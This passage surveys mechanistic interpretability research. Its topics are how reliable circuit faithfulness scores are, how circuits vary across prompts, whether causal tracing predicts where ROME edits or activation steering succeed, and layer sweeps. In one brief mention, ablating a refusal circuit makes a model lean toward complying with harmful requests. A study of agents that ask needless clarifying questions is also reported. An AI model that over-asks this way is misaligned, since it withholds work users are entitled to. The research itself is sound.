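| GPT-2 small | EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| GPT-2 small | EAP-GP, a variant with a different path | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| GPT-2 small | CD-T, which traces contributions without gradients | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.244 |
| Phi-2 | EAP-IG | 0.977 | 1.000 |

The Gemma circuit looks perfect on the patching test alone, but these circuits keep about 70% of the model's components. The corrupted activations also still supply everything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the sentence is about to name a person. A circuit can therefore pass if it contains the parts that respond to the difference between the prompts, even if it depends on the rest of the model for shared processing. Zero ablation removes that shared processing too, so a low ablation score doesn't prove that the circuit lacks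 something specific to the task.

The gap was even larger for a circuit that Seth and colleagues found for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit scored 0.85 with patching and −2.61 with ablation. With the rest of the model set to zero, the circuit leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless ones.

#### Does the higher score identify the better circuit?

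In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They calculated faithfulness from the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. On new prompts, they then measured how often each circuit gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the full model. For circuits from four discovery methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

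Both measurements replaced the rest of the model with activations from other prompts, so part of the disagreement may come from comparing probabilities with top answers. A small shift in probability can change which answer comes first. Geng and colleagues also made pairs of circuits by editing known ones. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit that faithfulness wrongly preferred was worse by an average of 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the task. On ten tasks in small models built around known circuits, it was worse by an average of 0.1 to 12 points.

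Changing the replacement activations had a much larger effect. On the task of completing a date with a later year, the worse of two edited circuits had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the worse circuit trailed the other by 25.5 points on average.

Geng and colleagues argue that replacing the rest of the model changes the inputs to the remaining components, so the faithfulness score partly measures how well a circuit works with unusual inputs. To test this, they restored some of the model's normal signals for 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked wrongly, and the ranking reversed in 96 of them. Because they selected pairs that were already misranked, the result supports their explanation but doesn't show how often it applies.

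### Do similar prompts give the same circuit?

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The most important layer changed with the wording:

| Prompt | Peak layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

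For two prompts about the Space Needle, the effect peaked at layers 18 and 14. These are single examples from a demonstration of a software tool, and a peak can shift easily when several layers have similar effects. Still, a researcher who traced only one of these prompts could have placed the model's recall of the fact anywhere from layer 12 to layer 20.

The circuit found also varies with the prompt's wording and the search settings. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), a circuit found on one prompt can fail on that prompt, while circuits found on its paraphrases succeed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* collected 330 circuits for the date task in GPT-2 small while varying several search settings. All of them left out the same 32,027 of the model's 32,491 connections, but of the remaining 464, only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

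Part of this variation comes from the sample of prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same larger set and compared the resulting circuits. A modified method, CEAP, gave circuits that were more consistent than those from EAP-IG and about equally faithful. Different sentence templates still led to distinct circuits, which suggests that more stable estimates won't remove all the variation.

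#### Different connections, same computation

Circuits that share few connections may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The input is five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and the model must produce the target. They ran separate searches for rare and common words, repeated each search three times with new words, and obtained 75 circuits.

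The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either one. In Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits for words of similar frequency had an average overlap of only 0.385. Yet across the five models, a circuit tested on the words from another search was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate as on the words from its own search. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range helped 81% to 97% as much on the other ranges as on their own range. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

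Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly showed that these models used different circuits for the two rules. On the copying task, circuits didn't always transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

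#### When the mechanisms do differ

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the form of the task as well as the words. They made variants of four tasks, such as sentences with two or three people, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant was still faithful on another. They counted a failure only if faithfulness dropped by more than it varied across resampled test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

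In one variant, Qwen2.5-7B had to say which object was in a given box. The circuit for the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. Pairs of circuits that transferred in neither direction had a median overlap of 0.45, not much below the 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, so overlap was a poor substitute for testing transfer.

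These results are compatible with those on copying. Changing which words the model copies left its computation much the same, but changing the structure of the question sometimes changed it more. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other.

A circuit with high faithfulness can also combine separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues then searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. A researcher who saw only the combined circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both.

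### Controls for a selected set

A faithfulness score needs a comparison with random sets of the same size. In Seth and colleagues' tests, the Gemma circuit with perfect patching scored only 1.2 times as high as a random set, while the corresponding Llama circuit scored 7.2 times as high. The ratio becomes meaningless if the random sets score zero or less, so they also calculate

z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

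If a circuit scores 0.9 and random sets average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the circuit's z-score is 4. All 75 circuits in the copying study outscored 100 random sets, but those sets were an easy comparison because they did not have to form connected paths through the model. Random sets drawn from the same layers as the circuit are harder to outscore.

The test prompts should not be ones used to choose the circuit or its size, because reusing prompts inflates the score. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits on one set of prompts, used a second to choose the cutoff and kept a third for the final test. For the John and Mary task, the benchmark's private test set also uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public training or test data. Testing new phrasings requires separate prompt variants like those of Rai and colleagues.

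Repeating the search on new samples shows which components or connections a researcher can rely on. Seth and colleagues found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 between circuits from three samples, but those circuits keep 70% of the components, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54. In the copying study, keeping only the connections that appeared in most of the repeated searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

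## Whether the located site is the right place to change the model

Researchers often locate a behaviour because they want to change it. The usual approach, "locate, then edit", assumes that the place where a model computes something is also the best place to alter it. Even a perfectly faithful circuit doesn't show that this is true, because faithfulness concerns what the model already does, and an edit has to make it do something new.

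The best place to change the model may also depend on the kind of change. A researcher can rewrite a weight matrix, train some layers further, or steer the model by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs.

### Editing a fact near the traced layers

The best early support for the assumption comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing had pointed to middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject, so the researchers developed a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to rewrite a fact in one of those MLPs. ROME treats the MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table. A key vector k, which represents the subject, goes in, and a value vector v, which carries facts about the subject, comes out. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME

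1. averages the MLP's neuron activations at "Tower" over several short texts that end with "The Eiffel Tower", which gives k;
2. searches for a vector v that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at "Tower";
3. changes W so that k now produces v.

The third step uses the formula

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the edit's effect on other subjects.

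In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new answer more probable than the old one almost every time, and it did the same on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the original answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

The researchers then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token. They carried over to rephrased prompts best at the 18th layer, near layer 15, where restoring the residual stream had its largest effect. Both results are averages over many facts. The researchers also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, tracing could point to a suitable region without identifying a best layer within it.

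### Does tracing predict which edits work?

If the assumption held for individual facts, editing a fact should work best at the layers where tracing finds it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Existing methods edited layers 4 to 9, but for many of these facts the tracing effect peaked outside that range, such as at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

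They used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured success as the share of the possible improvement:

rewrite score = [P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before] / [1 − P(new answer) before]

If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98, or 0.5.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

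| Information used | Variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Someone who already knows which layer the edit changes therefore gains only 0.1 percentage points from tracing the fact.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among those layers for tracing to explain. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues measured edits on rephrased prompts, used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset, or located facts by setting activations to zero. It held for other editing methods, including fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight could change.

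#### The variant where they were related

Hase and colleagues wondered whether the mismatch arose because editing and tracing ask the model to do different things. Tracing restores the right answer on a noisy prompt, while an ordinary edit inserts a wrong answer on a clean one. They therefore tried four other editing tasks:

| Task | Prompt | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Makes the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
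| Fact erasure | Clean | Makes the right answer less probable |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Makes the right answer more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noisy subject | Makes the right answer more probable |

Fact forcing is the task most similar to causal tracing, and the only one where tracing results had a clear positive relationship with editing success. With fine-tuning, adding tracing results to the choice of layer explained about 3% more of the variation in success, compared with at most 1.5% on the other tasks. The relationship was statistically reliable, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Fact amplification has the same goal but showed no such relationship, so the noisy prompt in fact forcing is probably the cause.

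Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that the residual stream accumulates at other layers. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the redundant fact retrieval that Hochman and colleagues later found in Llama and Qwen. The explanation also implies that a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact, because the edit might have worked just as well elsewhere.

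### Two diffusion models, two answers

Tracing and editing can still agree closely across layers when researchers average over facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested this at the last subject token by moving a window of four adjacent layers through each model, editing facts in that window, and comparing the editing success rate with the tracing effect in the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

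In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits continued to work well across a much wider range of layers. The locating method was not the source of this disagreement, since a gradient-based score and a test that set MLP outputs to zero both correlated with tracing at 0.98. As in GPT-J, an edit may work in layers that contribute little to recalling the original fact.

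These correlations compare averages for each layer, so LLaDA's 0.98 does not contradict the results of Hase and colleagues. A layer can have high average scores for both tracing and editing even if tracing an individual fact gives no information about where to edit it.

An edit can also fail for reasons unrelated to its location. In LLaDA, edits succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token, but only 27% when it was four tokens. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in an answer over several steps, and the researchers had optimised the edit only for the first step, when the whole answer is hidden. When they also optimised it for partly filled answers, success on four-token answers rose to 73%, with the edit in the same layers.

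### One wrong sign in a calculation

Steering acts on activations, as tracing does, so it might depend more on location than weight edits do. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with errors consisting of a single wrong plus or minus sign. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a four-by-four matrix as −3 × det(A11) − (−4) × det(A12) − (−4) × det(A13) − (−3) × det(A14), where A11 to A14 are smaller matrices. The third term should have been added. The later arithmetic was correct, but the answer was 323 instead of 83.

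They studied five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. The data comprised 3,253 solutions, some with a sign error and some correct. They used 1,000 to choose layers, directions and pass marks, and kept 2,253 new ones for testing. For every measurement they replayed the model's own solution up to the token just before the sign, and then calculated

sign lead = logit of the sign the model wrote − logit of the other sign

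#### Locating the sign

The logit lens measured how far one sign led the other at every layer. The lead was largest in the last quarter of the network for 72% to 97% of errors on determinants and 70% to 100% on integration, depending on the model. These figures exclude errors whose final lead was below two logits. Correct signs also appeared late, except Gemma's on determinants, so a sign's late appearance does not indicate an error.

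Direct logit attribution then identified the MLPs that contributed most to the lead. They were in layers 58 and 60 in Gemma-3-27B, 37 to 39 in Mistral-Small-24B, 37 and 39 in Phi-4, 77 and 79 in Llama-3.3-70B, and 75 and 78 in Qwen-2.5-72B. In each model these are among the last few layers.

Of these layers, the two in Qwen pushed towards a minus sign even when the model was writing a plus, and Agarwal and colleagues call them stamps. Llama's layer 79 pushed towards whichever sign the model was writing, and they call it an amplifier. Qwen's layer 77, between the two stamps, pushed towards plus when the model wrote one.

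#### Ablating and steering

Ablating any one attention head lowered the lead by at most about 0.5 logits, except for one head in Gemma on the integration problems used for choosing layers. Ablating a single MLP had an effect above 0.7 only in Llama. Agarwal and colleagues then ablated a set of five MLPs at once and compared the effect with that of ablating 40 random sets of five. They describe this ablation in two ways, as replacing the MLPs' outputs with their averages and as removing only the part of those outputs along one direction.

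For steering, they subtracted the unembedding vector for "+" from the one for "−", adjusted the result for the final normalisation, and scaled it to length one. With this direction d, they changed an MLP's output h to

new h = h − α(h · d)d

The edit multiplies the part of the output along d by (1 − α), so that part disappears at α = 1. At α = 3, the strength used for the main results, it reverses and doubles, so an MLP that had pushed 2 units towards minus now pushes 4 towards plus. They applied the edit to two MLPs in each model.

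The table gives the share of determinant errors that peaked late, using all the data, and then the results on new problems. The steering results cover errors in which the model wrote a minus:

| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Change in lead, chosen MLPs ablated | Change in lead, random MLPs ablated | Determinant errors flipped by steering | Integration errors flipped by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
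| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | −1.24 | +0.49 | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | −0.32 | −0.23 | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 |
| Phi-4 | 97% | −0.19 | −2.70 | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | −4.25 | −0.67 | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | −2.52 | −0.42 | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

Steering flipped 13 of 14 integration errors in Llama but only 3 of 68 in Phi-4, even though the signs appeared late at least as consistently in Phi-4. Llama's figure comes from a small sample, and its rate on the integration problems used to choose layers was 8 of 12.

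Ablation results also poorly predicted how easily a model could be steered. Ablating the chosen MLPs in Mistral hardly changed the average lead, yet Mistral was one of the easiest models to steer.

#### What the controls show

A random direction, scaled to make a change of the same size, flipped one of 923 cases, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing those layers.

But steering also reversed signs that were already correct. In Llama's determinants, it reversed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of the 72 correct plus signs. In Qwen, it reversed 66 of 159 correct minus signs and none of 29 plus signs. The direction represents "minus" and does not distinguish a wrong minus from a right one. In Mistral, steering was not even specific to minus signs, and reversed most of the correct plus signs as well.

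Patching gave a similar result. Replacing an activation in an incorrect solution with the average from correct solutions fixed almost no errors. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the activations at the stamp layers are much the same whether the sign is right or wrong.

In Llama, steering also flipped 29 of 68 wrong plus signs. This makes sense if its layers are amplifiers, because reversing their output pushes against whichever sign the model is writing. But this explanation doesn't account for why Llama's correct plus signs didn't flip.

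Agarwal and colleagues made their predictions before they scored the new problems, and 23 of 29 held, including the prediction that Phi-4 would resist steering. They scored only the sign, and at high steering strengths full solutions often ended without a readable answer, so the sign flips do not show that steering would correct the final result.

#### Why Phi-4 resists

Agarwal and colleagues give two main reasons. In Phi-4, about 15 late layers help write the sign, so changing two leaves most of them unchanged. The wrong sign also leads the right one by a median of 17.8 logits on determinants. On the problems used for choosing layers, ablating the 15 MLPs with the highest attribution all at once lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits.

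The margin seems to matter more for steering. On the new determinant problems, steering lowered Phi-4's lead by an average of 8.96 logits, about twice the 4.52 in Llama. The located layers in Phi-4 therefore give considerable control over the sign, but the average lead, around 19 logits, is larger than this reduction. Even when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the strength for each case, they flipped only about half of the errors. The flip rate depends on how much an intervention changes the lead and on how large the lead was beforehand, and only the first depends on the site.

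They also suggest that amplifiers are harder to steer than stamps. Their results don't support this well, since steering worked in Llama, which has the clearest amplifier.

Whether Phi-4 is as well localised as the other models depends on how localisation is defined. The comparison counts how often the lead peaks in the last quarter of the network, which is ten layers in Phi-4, but doesn't measure how many layers contribute. Direct attribution had already shown that contributions were spread nearly evenly across a band of layers in Phi-4 and concentrated in a few layers in the other models. A researcher who looked at the whole attribution plot would have had some reason to suspect that changing two layers might not be enough.

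### Training only the located layers

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tested steering and training at the same site in agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user might write "ship the draft addressed to Sam" when only one draft fits, and the agent asks which draft the user means. Four of the five models asked such questions on more than 80% of clear requests.

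At each layer, they trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to ask a question. They then moved the activation along the probe's direction, past the value typical of runs in which the model acted. At the best layer, this turned 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. Random directions changed at most 1 of 74, but that control used a milder strength. At that strength, the probe's direction changed only 12% to 20% in four of the models.

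Steering worked on all 24 of Phi-4's unnecessary questions, so resistance to steering isn't a fixed property of that model. Phi-4 asked a question in response to only about a third of clear requests, which suggests its preference for asking was often weak.

A second probe tested whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. In four of the models, the probe was usually right even when the model asked for clarification it didn't need. In the two models where Zavattari and colleagues edited this representation, the edit had almost no effect on whether the model asked. Although a probe could read the representation clearly, improving it would probably not have solved the problem in these models.

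#### The same band in five models

Next they tried to make the change permanent with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. In one version they trained only a band of layers around the steering site. In the other they trained all layers on the same data. They measured the result with a simulated overseer:

burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes

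To pass, a model had to cut interventions and burden by at least half, lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions, and lose no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

On Qwen2.5-3B, the band was layers 24 to 31 of 36. Training only the band adjusted 3.3 million parameters, compared with 15 million for all layers. The burden fell from about 1.4 to 0.225 with the restricted version and to 0.205 with the full one. But only the restricted version met every criterion. The full version lost 11 to 14 useful questions in every run and sometimes asked again after the user had answered.

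Most of the other models gave the opposite result:

| Model | Runs passed, located band only | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When training was restricted to a band of layers, gemma never asked a question, even when the request was ambiguous, partly because the band was too narrow. With three layers, gemma could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned to act but stopped asking questions. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn when a question was still useful, whereas Qwen learned this with 8 of its 36.

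Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which version would work best. Their first rule used the angle between the asking direction and a direction for the style of reply, and their second used the depth of the steering site. Both rules failed on new models, and the researchers did not propose a third.

Comparing a band with the whole model also doesn't show why training only the band worked better on Qwen. The reason might be the band's location, or just that training fewer layers limited side effects. Training an equally wide band elsewhere would help separate these explanations.

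### Sweeping the intervention itself

A more direct way to choose a layer is to apply the intended change at every layer and measure the result. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, did this for jealousy in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They looked at two causes of jealousy from psychology, superiority (another person does better) and relevance (the activity matters to how someone sees themselves).

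For each cause they wrote 200 pairs of short scenarios that differed only in that respect. The average difference in activations within the pairs gave a direction, from which they removed any overlap with the other directions. Then, at each layer in turn, they computed

new activation = h + αz or h − αz

where z is the direction and α the strength. They added the direction in scenarios that the model rated low for jealousy, subtracted it in scenarios rated high, and recorded how the rating changed on a five-point scale.

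The effects of steering were erratic in early layers and generally strongest and steadiest in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B, steering worked consistently from layer 23 onwards, so Shou and Guan used that layer for their final measurements. As a control, they also steered with a third direction, built from scenarios set on a Tuesday or a Thursday, and it had little effect.

The sweep used the same strength at every layer, 15 for Llama and Qwen and 3,000 for Gemma. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a fixed vector disturbs early layers proportionally more, which may explain some of the erratic results. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on introspection by scaling the added vector to the length of the activation.

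Shou and Guan also describe only one set of scenarios for both choosing the layer and measuring the final effect, which can make the chosen layer look better than it is. Zavattari and colleagues chose the layer and the strength on training requests, then tested that choice once on new requests. Their success rate in OLMo-3 was 72%, compared with the 80% they would have gotten by choosing the best layer on the test requests.

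#### Sweeps for weight edits

The same approach works for edits to weights. Because tracing did not reliably identify the best layers, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tried every window of four adjacent layers on 500 facts. It ranked the windows by how often the edit worked on the original prompt and on rephrased ones, and chose layers 4 to 7 for both LLaDA and Dream. The ranking left out damage to other facts because the windows that did the least damage tended to be those where the edit was weak.

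A sweep takes more work when each test requires training. Steering Gemma-3-12B at each of its 48 layers with three strengths takes 144 runs per prompt, but testing where to train takes a separate training run for each band of layers. Localisation can reduce the number of places to test. For example, causal tracing pointed to the last subject token, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

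Even the choice of token needs checking. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, tracing had its largest effect at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at its last token.
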